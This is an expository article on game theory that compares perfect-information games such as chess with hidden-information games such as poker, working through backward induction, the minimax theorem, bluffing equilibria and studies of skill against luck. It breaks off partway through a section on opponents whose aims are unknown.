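# Strategic competition with hidden intentions compared with perfect-information games

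## What is hidden: perfect, imperfect and incomplete information

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game can be chess, an auction, a price war or an arms race. It has players, rules about who may do what and when, and outcomes that each player ranks. Theorists sort games by what the players know while they play, because this knowledge affects which choices are rational. Chess players see every piece on the board, and each knows that the other wants to win. Poker players hold cards that their opponents cannot see. A government on the edge of war may conceal how many missiles it has, where it means to attack and what terms it would accept.

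The standard terms are these:

- A game has *perfect information* if every player who moves knows everything that has happened in the game so far.
- It has *imperfect information* if some player must move without knowing some earlier move, deal or position.
- It has *incomplete information* if some player does not know another player's aims, abilities or options.

Endriss (2024), in the lecture slides *Game Theory 2024*, gives an example each of imperfect and incomplete information. In Battleship, information is imperfect because you do not know where your opponent has put the ships, which is a fact about an earlier move. When you haggle over a carpet, information is incomplete because you do not know the lowest price the seller would take, which is a fact about the seller. Poker has imperfect but complete information because the cards are secret, but everyone knows the rules and knows that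 everyone wants the money. Haggling can be the reverse, since both sides have heard every offer but neither knows the other's limit. John Harsanyi found a way to treat an unknown aim as if it were a hidden deal of the cards, so the same mathematics can cover both. Not all authors use the terms this way. Amir and Evstigneev (2016), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, use "complete information" for chess and similar games.

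### Chess as a tree

Theorists use a *game tree* to represent a game in which players take turns. Each node is a point where a player has to move, and each branch from it is a legal move. In chess, the opening position has 20 branches, one for each of White's possible first moves. Black has 20 replies to each, so there are 400 nodes after each side has moved once. The branches stop at endings, where the game is over. Every ending has a *payoff* for each player, a number that records how good the result is for that player. In chess, a win is 1, a draw is 0 and a loss is −1. The two players' payoffs always add up to zero, which makes chess a *zero-sum game*, one in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss.

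A *strategy* specifies a move for every node at which the player might have to choose, including nodes the player never expects to reach. In chess, Black's strategy must include a reply to each of White's 20 possible first moves. Black has 20 legal replies to each, so the number of ways to choose these first replies alone is 20^20, or about 10^26. Once both players have fixed their strategies, every move and the ending are determined.

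An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Theorists usually also assume that the players have *common knowledge* of the game, meaning that everyone knows the rules and the payoffs, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. This assumption is mild for two people playing chess but can be very strong for two governments.

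### Working backwards from the end

Here is a made-up fragment from the end of a chess game. White can push a pawn or take Black's queen.

- If White pushes the pawn, Black can capture it, after which White wins, or can ignore it and give checkmate.
- If White takes the queen, Black can recapture with the king, which leads to a draw, or with the rook, after which White wins.

The analysis starts with Black's choices. If White pushes the pawn, Black gives checkmate, so the push is worth −1 to White. If White captures the queen, Black recaptures with the king, so the capture is worth 0. White therefore takes the queen, and the fragment is a draw. Two of its four endings are wins for White, but White reaches them only if Black blunders.

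This is *backward induction*. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) presents it as an algorithm for any finite tree and any number of players. The algorithm finds a node whose branches all lead directly to endings and picks the ending with the highest payoff for the player who moves there. It writes that ending's payoffs on the node, removes everything below it, and treats the node as an ending from then on. It repeats these steps until only the starting node is left. If a player has two equally good branches, the algorithm can pick either, so a game with ties may have several solutions.

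The procedure also eliminates empty threats. In one of Apt and Simon's examples, player 1 picks heads or tails, and player 2 sees the choice and responds.

| Player 1 picks | Player 2 answers | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Heads | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| Tails | Heads | −1 | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | −10 | 0 |

Suppose player 2 plans to answer tails no matter what, and player 1 picks heads to avoid the −10. Neither gains by changing only their own strategy, so this is an equilibrium. But it depends on a bluff, because if player 1 did pick tails, player 2 would have to give up a payoff of 1 to carry out the threat. Reinhard Selten's stricter notion, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every node onward, including nodes that play never reaches. Apt and Simon prove that backward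 induction finds exactly the subgame perfect equilibria.

### What Zermelo and Kuhn proved

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first formal theorem about games in 1913. In its usual modern form, the theorem is that exactly one of three things is true of chess: White can force a win, Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. To force a result means to have a strategy that brings it about whatever the other side does. The theorem does not establish which of the three cases is true, so it remains possible that Black, who moves second, has a winning strategy.

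Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's paper into English and found that most textbooks misdescribe it. Zermelo did not use backward induction. His version of chess had no rule to end long games, so play could go on forever, and he counted endless play as a draw. He first asked what it means for a position to be winning in purely mathematical terms, and the three cases follow from his answer. He was more interested in how long a forced win can take. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions, because a longer win would have to pass through some position twice, and White could have played the first time as White did the second. Dénes Kőnig pointed out in 1927 that this argument assumes Black would also play the same way both times. Zermelo supplied a new proof, and László Kalmár later showed that the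 original idea could be made to work. According to Schwalbe and Walker, backward induction first appears as a method of proof in 1944, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved a much more general result, that every finite game of perfect information, with any number of players and any payoffs, has an equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random. (A different theorem from the same paper, about two ways of describing random strategies, is also often called "Kuhn's theorem".) Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, proves the result by building up from small game trees to large ones. A tree that consists of a single ending needs no choices. For a larger tree, suppose that every smaller tree already has a solution. Each branch from the starting node leads into one of those smaller trees, so the player who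 moves first can choose, without randomizing, the branch whose solution gives them the highest payoff.

Etessami's proof covers games with dice. It replaces each chance node with the average of the payoffs below it, weighted by their probabilities, and then continues as before. Suppose a backgammon player has a move that wins with 20 of the 36 possible rolls and loses with the other 16. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that move is worth 20/36 − 16/36, or 1/9, and the player should prefer it to any move worth less. The roll decides who wins, but the player still has a best move and can announce it without harm. A game of backgammon can in principle go on forever, so strictly speaking the theorem covers a version with a cap on its length. Authors differ on whether backgammon has perfect information. Some say it doesn't, because nobody knows a roll before it happens. It does under the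 definition used here, which only requires players to know what has happened so far, because both players see every roll as it falls.

None of this shows how to play chess, because backward induction starts from the endings and chess has far too many of them. Etessami illustrates the problem with a tree 200 moves deep and five choices at each node, which gives 5^200 nodes, or about 6 × 10^139. Zermelo called the number of possible continuations a "practically insurmountable obstacle". A computer search finished in 2007 showed that checkers, a smaller game, ends in a draw if both sides play their best. Nobody has proved which of the three cases holds for chess. Strong players and programs look some way ahead and estimate the outcome from the positions they reach.

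### Hiding one move

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which secrecy matters. Two players each lay down a coin. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses a penny to player 2 if they differ.

If player 1 goes first with the coin in plain view, player 2 has four possible strategies: always heads, always tails, copy player 1, or do the opposite. Doing the opposite wins whichever side player 1 shows, and backward induction gives this strategy immediately.

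If player 1 covers the coin, the tree keeps the same nodes, branches and payoffs, but player 2 can no longer tell whether player 1 chose heads or tails. Those two nodes now form an *information set*, a set of situations that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn. A strategy has to name one move for the whole set, because a player cannot act on a difference they cannot see. That rules out "copy" and "do the opposite", and leaves player 2 with only "heads" and "tails". Endriss describes games with hidden moves as ordinary trees in which the players may not use certain strategies. He adds that the same moves must be available at every node in an information set, since otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart by their options.

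Backward induction now breaks down. At player 2's turn heads is the better choice at one node and tails at the other, so there is no single best branch to keep. Nor does any fixed pair of choices hold still:

- If both show heads, player 2 would rather have shown tails.
- If player 1 shows heads and player 2 tails, player 1 would rather have shown tails.
- If both show tails, player 2 would rather have shown heads.
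- If player 1 shows tails and player 2 heads, player 1 would rather have shown heads.

The list has returned to its starting point, so there is no equilibrium in fixed choices. Neither side of the coin is a safe choice, because an opponent who guesses it takes the penny. Player 2 could be certain of winning when the coin was in view, but neither player can be sure of winning when it is covered. The solution is to choose at random, and von Neumann's minimax theorem, explained in the next section, shows what that achieves.

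Laying both coins down at once would have the same effect as covering the first one. Game theorists therefore treat simultaneous moves as hidden moves. The analysis depends on what each player knows when choosing, regardless of who moves first.

### Four things a player may not know

The everyday phrase "hidden intentions" covers several gaps in knowledge. A player may not know what the other side has already done, what resources it can fight or bargain with, what it wants, or what it will do next.

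| Game | Past moves | Resources | Aims | Future plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Open | Open | Known | Hidden |
| Matching pennies, coin covered | Hidden | Open | Known | Hidden |
| Battleship | Hidden (where the ships are) | Open | Known | Hidden |
| Poker | Open (the bets) | Hidden (the cards) | Known | Hidden |
| Haggling | Open (the offers) | Sometimes hidden | Hidden (the price limit) | Hidden |
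| War | Often hidden | Often hidden | Often hidden | Hidden |

The right-hand column shows that future plans are hidden in every row, and in chess they are the only thing hidden. Plans differ from the other items in the table because they concern moves that nobody has made yet, while past moves, resources and aims are already settled when a player has to choose. In chess, each move appears on the board before the opponent has to answer it.

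A chess player might object that this makes the game sound more open than it is. Players disguise attacks and set traps, and professionals keep their prepared openings secret. They seem to be hiding their intentions and benefiting from it.

Hiding your intentions in a perfect-information game does not help against best play. Suppose that chess is a draw, as many players suspect. White then has a strategy that secures at least a draw against every possible reply, so White could show it to Black before the game and Black would still do no better than draw. Black also has a strategy that secures at least a draw, whatever White has kept secret, so White gains nothing by concealment. The same argument works if the true result is a win for one side. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who reveals a fixed choice in advance loses the penny.

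Traps work because nobody plays perfectly. The pawn push in the fragment above is a trap. White wins if Black takes the pawn, but White is checkmated if Black doesn't. All the facts are on the board, and White is betting that Black will miss one, which can be sensible. In *Some moral and technical consequences of automation*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote that reasoning through every best reply to every best reply in checkers is an "impossible task", and that there is no reason to think it the best policy against an opponent with the same limits. Home preparation is slightly different because it hides a real fact about the player, which is what they have already worked out. Chess between people therefore involves some incomplete information. This comes from the players' limits and would shrink as they got better at calculating, whereas even perfect calculation would not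 reveal the hidden coin in matching pennies.

The argument about the printed strategy also depends on chess being zero-sum. When players can gain or lose together, a future plan can matter a great deal even if nothing else is hidden. Apt and Simon's example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it continue. In their six-step version, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are as follows.

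| Who stops, and when | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, step 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2, step 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Player 1, step 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2, step 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Player 1, step 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Player 2, step 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Nobody | 6 | 5 |

At step 6, player 2 prefers 6 to 5 and stops. Player 1 foresees this at step 5 and stops for 5 instead of 4. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so player 1 stops at step 1 and the players get 1 and 0, although they could have had 6 and 5.

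Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, and some theorists take it as a reason to doubt the method. Robert Aumann proved that players reach the backward induction result if there are no ties between payoffs and the players' rationality is common knowledge, which is a demanding condition. If player 1 thinks there is a fair chance that player 2 will let the game run on for a while, continuing is the better choice. A winning strategy in chess needs no such condition because it wins against any opponent. In the centipede game, the players can see every past move and know each other's payoffs, but the right move still depends on a guess about what the other person will do.

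Von Neumann thought that chess fell outside his subject for roughly these reasons. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski later recalled suggesting chess to him as an example of what the theory of games was about, and von Neumann disagreed. The abstract of Michael Bowling's talk on poker, VideoLectures' *von Neumann's Dream* (2017), quotes the central part of the reply, that real life is not like chess and "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". In a longer version on the quotation site Quotewise, von Neumann says that chess is not a game but "a well-defined form of computation". The exact words are uncertain, because a quotation site is weak evidence and they come to us through Bronowski's memory. Zermelo had closed his 1913 paper with a similar thought. In Schwalbe and Walker's translation, chess would "lose the character of a game" if anyone settled exactly whether the opening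 position is a win. Zermelo was describing what would happen once someone found the answer, whereas for von Neumann, on Bronowski's account, it was enough that an answer exists.

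## Why hidden information makes random play rational

With the coin covered in matching pennies, neither player can safely choose heads or tails, but either can safely choose at random. Suppose player 1 tosses the coin and covers it as it lands. It will match player 2's coin half the time, whatever player 2 does, so player 1 breaks even on average. Even if player 2 is a brilliant judge of character, they can't do better than break even, because player 1 has made no decision for them to guess.

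A *mixed strategy* is a plan for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and a *pure strategy* is a plan without randomness. Every finite game of perfect information has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but when something is hidden, players may need mixed ones.

### The minimax theorem

The idea of randomizing on purpose is much older than game theory. The essay *John von Neumann’s Minimax Theorem* (2021) traces it to 1713, when a man named Waldegrave worked out a mixed strategy for the card game Le Her. *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel studied such strategies in the 1920s but suspected that some games might have no solution even when the players mix. Von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a solution in mixed strategies. He presented the result in Göttingen in December 1926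 and published it in 1928.

*John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann first reduced the whole game to one choice for each player. A strategy covers every situation that can arise, so the players could write their strategies down in advance and let a referee play the game out. If the rules included dice or a deal of cards, he replaced the result with its average over the possible rolls or deals. The game then becomes a table in which player 1 picks a row x and player 2 picks a column y without knowing the row. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount g(x, y) in that cell.

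Suppose, contrary to the rules, that player 2 learns the row before choosing a column. Player 1 should then pick the row whose smallest entry is largest, which guarantees at least max min g. If player 1 instead learns the column first, player 2 should pick the column whose largest entry is smallest, which limits the loss to min max g. Learning the other player's choice never makes a player worse off, so max min g is at most min max g. In chess the two are equal, so White could reveal a best strategy to Black without losing any advantage. In matching pennies they are −1 and 1, and pure strategies alone don't determine a value between them.

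Von Neumann closed the gap by letting each player pick probabilities instead of a row or column. He imagined a player drawing a numbered ticket from an urn and using the strategy with that number. If player 1 uses row p with probability ξ_p, and player 2 uses column q with probability η_q, the average payment is

h(ξ, η) = Σ_p Σ_q g(p, q) ξ_p η_q

The *minimax theorem* states that

max_ξ min_η h(ξ, η) = min_η max_ξ h(ξ, η)

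This common number is the *value* of the game. Player 1 has a mixed strategy that wins at least the value on average against every opponent, and player 2 has one that concedes no more than the value on average. Karlin and Peres (2015) emphasize in *Game Theory, Alive* that the guarantee holds even if each player knows the other's strategy. An opponent may know the probabilities but not which move was drawn.

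In his famously hard proof, von Neumann changed one probability for each player at a time, which reduced the problem to a payoff that depends on two numbers, one chosen by each player. For every choice by player 1, player 2 has an interval of best replies, and player 1 has an interval of best answers to those replies. Von Neumann needed a choice by player 1 that lies within the interval of best answers it leads to, because neither player would then want to change. If no such choice existed, every interval would lie entirely above or entirely below the choice that led to it. Both cases would occur, so the intervals would have to jump from one side to the other somewhere, but the payoff changes too smoothly to allow that. Mathematicians now recognize this as a fixed-point argument, though Kjeldsen doubts that von Neumann saw the connection in 1928.

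The theorem guarantees only an average result, so a player with an optimal strategy can still lose any particular game. It applies only to two players whose interests are directly opposed. An optimal strategy gives each player the best result in the worst case, and Kjeldsen notes that some critics find this aim too defensive.

In a game with several moves, a player can randomize by drawing one complete strategy before the game starts, as in von Neumann's urn, or by tossing a coin at each decision. Endriss gives an example in which the difference matters. Ann has to move left or right twice, and she wins if she makes the same move both times. She forgets her first move before she makes the second. She always wins if she tosses one coin in advance to choose between "left twice" and "right twice", but she wins only half the time if she tosses a coin at each step. Kuhn proved that the two methods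 are equivalent for players who never forget what they have seen and done, so a poker player can safely randomize one bet at a time.

### A bluffing game worked through

In this small version of poker, each player puts 1 chip in the pot. Player 1 draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low and looks at it. Player 2 holds a middle card, which beats Low and loses to High, and both players know this. Player 1 can then check, adding nothing, or bet 1 more chip.

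- If player 1 checks, they compare cards, and the winner gains 1.
- If player 1 bets and player 2 folds, player 1 gains 1.
- If player 1 bets and player 2 calls by adding 1 chip, they compare cards, and the winner gains 2.

Player 1 should always bet with High, because checking wins 1, while betting wins 1 if player 2 folds and 2 if player 2 calls. The remaining decisions are whether player 1 bluffs by betting with Low and whether player 2 calls. If neither player randomizes, player 1's average result per hand is as follows.

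| Player 1 with Low | Player 2 always calls | Player 2 always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs | 0 | 1 |
| Never bluffs | 1/2 | 0 |

The top left entry, for example, is 0 because player 1 wins 2 with High and loses 2 with Low. As in matching pennies, no cell is stable. If player 1 always bluffs, player 2 should call. If player 2 always calls, player 1 should stop bluffing. Player 2 should then fold, and player 1 should then bluff again. In von Neumann's terms, max min is 0 and min max is 1/2, so the value lies between them.

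Player 1's best bluffing rate is the one at which calling and folding give player 2 the same average result. If player 1 bets with every High card and a share b of the Low cards, a bet comes from a High card with probability 1/(1 + b) and from a Low card with probability b/(1 + b). Calling loses 2 against High and wins 2 against Low, for an average of (2b − 2)/(1 + b), while folding always loses 1. The two are equal when 2b − 2 = −1 − b, which gives b = 1/3. If player 1 bluffed less than this, player 2 would do better to fold every time, and if player 1 bluffed more, player 2 would do better to call every time.

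The share of bets that player 2 calls, c, follows in the same way. With Low, a check loses 1. A bluff wins 1 when player 2 folds and loses 2 when player 2 calls, so it averages (1 − c) − 2c, or 1 − 3c. The two are equal when 1 − 3c = −1, so c = 2/3.

With High, player 1 now always wins one chip and wins a second two-thirds of the time, for an average of 5/3. With Low, player 1 loses 1 chip on average, whether bluffing or not. Each card comes up half the time, so player 1 wins an average of (5/3 − 1)/2, or 1/3 of a chip, per hand.

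In six typical hands, player 1 holds High three times and bets each time, and holds Low three times and bluffs once. Player 2 faces four bets. Calling all four loses 2 chips three times and wins 2 chips once, for a net loss of 4 chips, the same as folding to all four. Player 2 wins 1 chip from each of the two Low hands that player 1 checks, so player 1 finishes 2 chips ahead, an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand.

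For any b and c, player 1's average result is (2b + c − 3bc)/2. If b is 1/3, c cancels out, so player 2 cannot reduce the average by calling more or less. Likewise, b cancels out if c is 2/3. The next table shows player 1's average result at other bluffing rates if player 2 knows the rate and plays the best reply.

| Share of Low cards bluffed | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's average per hand |
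|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always fold | 0 |
| 1/4 | Always fold | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | Any | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Always call | 1/4 |
| 1 | Always call | 0 |

If player 1 had to play with the card face up, player 2 would fold to High and call any bet made with Low. Player 1 would win 1 with High and lose 1 with Low, so the value of the game would be 0. Hiding the card is therefore worth 1/3 of a chip to player 1, but only if player 1 bluffs at a sensible rate. Player 1 gains nothing by never bluffing, because every bet then reveals a High card, or by always bluffing, because player 2 then calls every bet.

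The extra 1/3 comes from the hands where player 1 holds High. Player 1 wins an average of 5/3 with High instead of 1, because player 2 has to call often enough to make bluffing unprofitable. Player 1 loses 1 on average with Low whether or not it bluffs, so the benefit of bluffing is that it gives player 2 a reason to call when player 1 has High.

### Three-card poker

Endriss solves a similar game with a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in 1 dollar and draws a card, and player 1 must either bet another dollar or fold. In equilibrium, player 1 always bets with the king and the queen and bluffs with the jack 1/3 of the time. Player 2 always calls with the king, never calls with the jack, and calls with the queen 1/3 of the time. When player 1 holds the jack, player 2 is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, so player 2 calls a bluff with probability (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, as in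 the High/Low game. The rates match because the stakes of a bluff are the same in both games, so the same calling rate makes bluffing no better than folding.

Harold Kuhn's version, published in 1950, is the standard small test case for research on poker. Sturtevant's *Lecture 10* (2011) gives the rules. The deck again has three cards, each player puts in 1 chip and draws one card, and a bet is 1 chip. The first player can check or bet. After a bet, the second player can call or fold. After a check, the second player can check or bet. If both players check, they compare cards. If the second player bets, the first player can call or fold.

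If both sides play optimally, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game, because the second player sees whether the first has checked before acting. The first player has many equally good strategies. One is to check every card and then, if the second player bets, fold the jack, call with the king, and call with the queen 1/3 of the time. After a check, the second player's optimal strategy is to bet every king and to bluff by betting the jack 1/3 of the time.

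Kuhn poker also shows what critics mean by "too defensive". Sturtevant includes results for a program that samples the cards it cannot see, solves each sample as if all the cards were face up, and averages the answers. This method ignores what a player's bets reveal. In the second seat, the program won the full 1/18 (0.056) chips per game against an equilibrium player, but lost 0.166 against an opponent playing the best reply to it. The equilibrium player was safe, but gained nothing from the program's weaknesses, which the other opponent could exploit.

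### Why keep to the right frequencies?

In the solution to the High/Low game, player 2 calls 2/3 of the time, so player 1 loses 1 on average with Low, whether by bluffing or by checking. Player 1 could bluff every time, or never, and do no worse against this opponent. But the equilibrium requires player 1 to bluff exactly 1/3 of the time with Low, because at any other frequency player 2 would no longer have a reason to call 2/3 of the time.

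Von Neumann explained random play as protection against being predicted. If player 1 bluffs half the time, player 1's average drops from 1/3 to 1/4 of a chip if player 2 notices, but is unchanged otherwise. Bluffing at the right frequency protects against that loss, and it makes most sense when opponents can study each other. Online poker players do this by buying records of past hands and using software to track how others play. Programs for Stratego and Fog of War chess, which a later section covers, also randomize their moves to avoid being predicted.

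Insurance is a weaker reason to randomize when two strangers play once and neither can learn the other's habits. Randomizing at the equilibrium rate can also reduce winnings. If player 2 folds too often, player 1 should bluff with every Low card and can win up to 1 chip per hand instead of 1/3. But player 2 may catch on, so a player 1 who departs from the equilibrium is betting that player 2 will be slower to adapt.

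In 1973 Harsanyi offered a different answer, called *purification*, which removes the indifference. He assumed that payoffs always differ a little from what the rules list, because moods and tastes shift them, and that each player knows only their own. Suppose player 1 gets a private thrill from bluffing, equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 0.1 chips, and player 2 gets a similar thrill from calling. In equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with Low whenever the thrill is worth more than about 0.068 chips, and player 2 calls whenever it is worth more than about 0.031. Each has a clear best action on nearly every hand, so neither randomizes. But because neither can see the other's mood, player 1 appears to bluff at random with about 32% of Low cards, and player 2 appears to call about 69% of bets at random. If the thrills are worth at most 0.01 chips, the figures become 33.2% and 66.9%,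 very close to 1/3 and 2/3. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, the equilibria with small private disturbances approach the mixed equilibrium as the disturbances shrink.

This explains why a player might settle on the right frequencies without trying to randomize. It adds hidden tastes to a game that already has a hidden card, but the players still need the right cut-offs. For example, player 1 would bluff far too often if they bluffed whenever the thrill was worth more than 0.02 chips.

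In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger went further and interpreted the probabilities as the opponent's beliefs. On their reading, "player 1 bluffs with probability 1/3" describes what player 2 expects. Player 1 may have made a firm decision, as long as player 2 doesn't know what it is. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that in a two-player game, if each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects, then the two sets of expectations form an equilibrium. Games with more players require stricter conditions. Nobody has to randomize, and the puzzle about frequencies disappears because players have no frequencies to keep to. However, the theorem doesn't explain how player 2 came to expect exactly 1/3, or how player 1 learned of that expectation.

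Philip Reny and Arthur Robson combined the two approaches in 2004. In their model, each player privately assigns some probability to the opponent finding out their strategy. A player who worries about this has a positive reason to randomize, and the opponent is unsure how worried the player is. An equilibrium frequency of 1/3 then comes partly from actual randomizing and partly from the opponent's uncertainty about the player.

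All these accounts give the same numbers for the High/Low game, so the choice between them matters mainly for how one applies the result. The insurance account is advice suited to a player whose habits can be studied, such as a computer program that anyone can play thousands of times. When a government faces a particular crisis only once, the probabilities are easier to understand as the rival's uncertainty about a decision the government has already made. In both cases, the opponent must be unable to predict the action. Many players find it difficult to be unpredictable, and a later section reports that language models randomize too little.

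### Three senses of chance

Chance has now come up in three different ways.

- A *belief* contains probabilities because a player doesn't know some fact. In the High/Low game, player 2 starts out thinking that High is as likely as Low. After seeing a bet from an optimal player 1, player 2 should put the probability of High at 3/4, and after a check at 0. The card itself is already fixed and does not change.
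- *Deliberate randomness* is something a player puts into their own actions, such as bluffing with one Low card in three.
- *Luck* is the part of the result that neither player controls, such as the deal of the cards.

A game can have one of these without the others. Backgammon has plenty of luck but never requires deliberate randomness. Matching pennies has no dice or cards, but its players have to randomize, which makes the result depend on luck. According to *John von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, von Neumann observed in 1928 that chance plays a part even in games whose rules leave no place for it. Poker has all three. Chess needs neither luck nor deliberate randomness, although players may hold beliefs about each other's preparation.

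People often confuse different kinds of chance. When they call poker a gamble, they usually mean the luck of the deal, which would remain if everyone played with open cards. They may also call a bluff a gamble because the bluffer does not know how the opponent will respond. In war, a side can also pressure its opponent by creating a risk that it does not fully control. The section on hidden strength and resolve covers such threats.

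### How much luck there is in chess and poker

Luck is the easiest of the three to measure, because it limits how well past results predict future ones. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, used this to compare games. They worked with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Everyone starts with the same rating, which rises after a better result than expected and falls after a worse one. The expected score of player i against player j, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2, is

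E = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A lead of 100 rating points therefore means an expected score of 0.64. For each game, the researchers set how fast ratings changed to make them predict results as accurately as possible. If a game were pure luck, everyone's rating would stay close to the starting point. The more a game depends on skill, the further the ratings spread, so the researchers used the standard deviation of the ratings to measure how much skill matters.

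The data included about 4.25 million chess games from 2000 to 2016 and 191,704 two-player online tournaments of no-limit Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of online poker, with an entry fee of $3.50. A poker "match" is a whole tournament, which ends when one player has all the chips, so some of the luck of single hands has averaged out. The researchers replaced a random half of the chess results with coin flips to create a benchmark for a game that is half skill and half luck. The table gives results for players with at least 25 matches.

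| Game | Spread of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches before that player is probably ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Tennis | 218.8 | 77.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

"Probably ahead" means that there is a more than 75% chance that the better player has won more than half the matches. Poker falls well short of the half-random benchmark. Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three-quarters of the chess results with coin flips to make the spread as narrow as poker's. They conclude that poker depends mostly on chance, but they also find that past results are a statistically significant predictor of future ones in every two-player game they tested, including poker.

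Backgammon scores almost the same as poker for luck, although nothing in backgammon is hidden. The luck in these figures therefore doesn't measure hidden information, because dice alone can produce as much luck as hidden cards do.

The measure also depends on who plays and in what format. Duersch and colleagues point out that if all the chess players in a sample were equally good, their method would classify chess as a game of chance. The better poker player's expected score drops to 50.9% when the sample includes everyone, not just players with at least 25 matches. In a follow-up on online poker, Lambrecht found a narrower spread of ratings in faster games and at higher stakes, and a wider spread in Omaha, another variety of poker, than in Texas Hold'em. "Poker is 25% skill" would therefore be too simple a summary, because the figures describe particular groups of players in particular formats.

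*The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker* (Levitt and Miles, 2011) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Levitt and Miles studied the 32,496 players in the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of 57 tournaments in Las Vegas. Before looking at the results, they classed 720 players as highly skilled based on published rankings and earlier winnings. These players had an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost an average of 15.6%. Levitt and Miles call this strong evidence that poker is a game of skill.

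A few large prizes account for much of the gap. About 90% of the entrants in a typical tournament win nothing, and the winner takes a large share of the money. Without the Main Event, the largest tournament, the skilled players' return falls to 9.8%, against a loss of 13.8% for the rest. Levitt and Miles used six lists to identify skilled players, and those on one list, past winners of a World Series tournament, lost 14.3% as a group. The results also cover only one summer. But the skilled players did better both with and without the Main Event, and Levitt and Miles had chosen them in advance, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

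The two studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest. Levitt and Miles also compared skilled players with others in pairs, as far as their data allowed, and the skilled player finished higher in 54.9% of the pairings. That is close to the 53.3% in the online data, although the groups differ. Levitt and Miles compare their figure with baseball, which undoubtedly takes skill, and where the previous year's playoff teams won 55.7% of their games against teams that had missed the playoffs. Duersch and colleagues compare theirs with chess, where the better player's advantage is much larger. Skill clearly matters in poker, but it decides only a small part of any one match.

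The better player therefore loses more single games in poker than in chess. In 100 matches, a poker player who is one standard deviation better than the opponent should expect to lose about 47. In chess, the weaker player takes about 27 of the 100 points, some through draws.

The better player still wins in the long run because an advantage adds up faster than luck. With a 53.3% chance of winning each match, the better player has an expected lead of 0.066 × n after n matches, while the typical swing due to luck is only about √n. After 105 matches, the expected lead is about 7 wins and the typical swing about 10, so the better player is ahead roughly three times out of four. After 1,000 matches, the lead is about 66 and the swing about 32, which raises that to around 98%. The same applies to the High/Low game, although player 1's advantage there comes from the hidden card, not skill. An optimal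 player 1 loses 4 hands in 9 to an optimal player 2, but has an over 98% chance of being ahead after 100 hands.

*Beyond Chance* (2015) gives one estimate for real poker, based on 456 million player-hand observations from online games. As Duersch and colleagues summarize it, a player in the top 1% needs about 1,500 hands to have a better than 75% chance of being ahead of a player in the bottom 1%. Online professionals get through hands quickly because they play several matches at once for many hours a day. They also choose their opponents. The average difference in skill between two opponents is 1.32 standard deviations in two-player poker, because strong players look for weak ones, compared with 0.66 in chess, because players and organizers look for even matches.

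## Not knowing what the opponent wants

The minimax guarantee holds against every strategy an opponent could use, so it does not depend on the opponent's reasons. In the High/Low game, player 2 may want the money, want to impress someone at the table, or be drunk. An optimal player 1 has the same guarantee without knowing which is true.

### A guarantee that is too low

In any finite game, a player can work out which strategy has the best worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game this worst case is realistic, because the opponent gains exactly what the player loses. When the players' interests partly overlap, it is less realistic, because few opponents would do the player as much harm as possible regardless of the harm to themselves.

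Suppose two armed neighbours, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or strike first, without seeing the other's choice. These are A's payoffs, and a peaceful B has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | −5 |
| A strikes | 1 | 0 |

Striking guarantees A at least 0, and no other plan, even a random one, guarantees more. But if two peaceful neighbours both play safe this way, they get 0 each when they could have had 3 each.

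With three players the guarantee can be worthless even if the game is zero-sum. In an example from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, the third pays each of them 1/2. No choice protects a player from losing 1, the worst result in the game, because the other two can always name each other. Likewise, two poker players who secretly cooperate can beat a third who plays an equilibrium strategy.

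In such games a player has to estimate what the others want. Suppose B is hostile with probability p, a hostile B always strikes, and a peaceful B always holds back. A's average payoffs are then

- hold back: 3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p
- strike: 1(1 − p) + 0p = 1 − p

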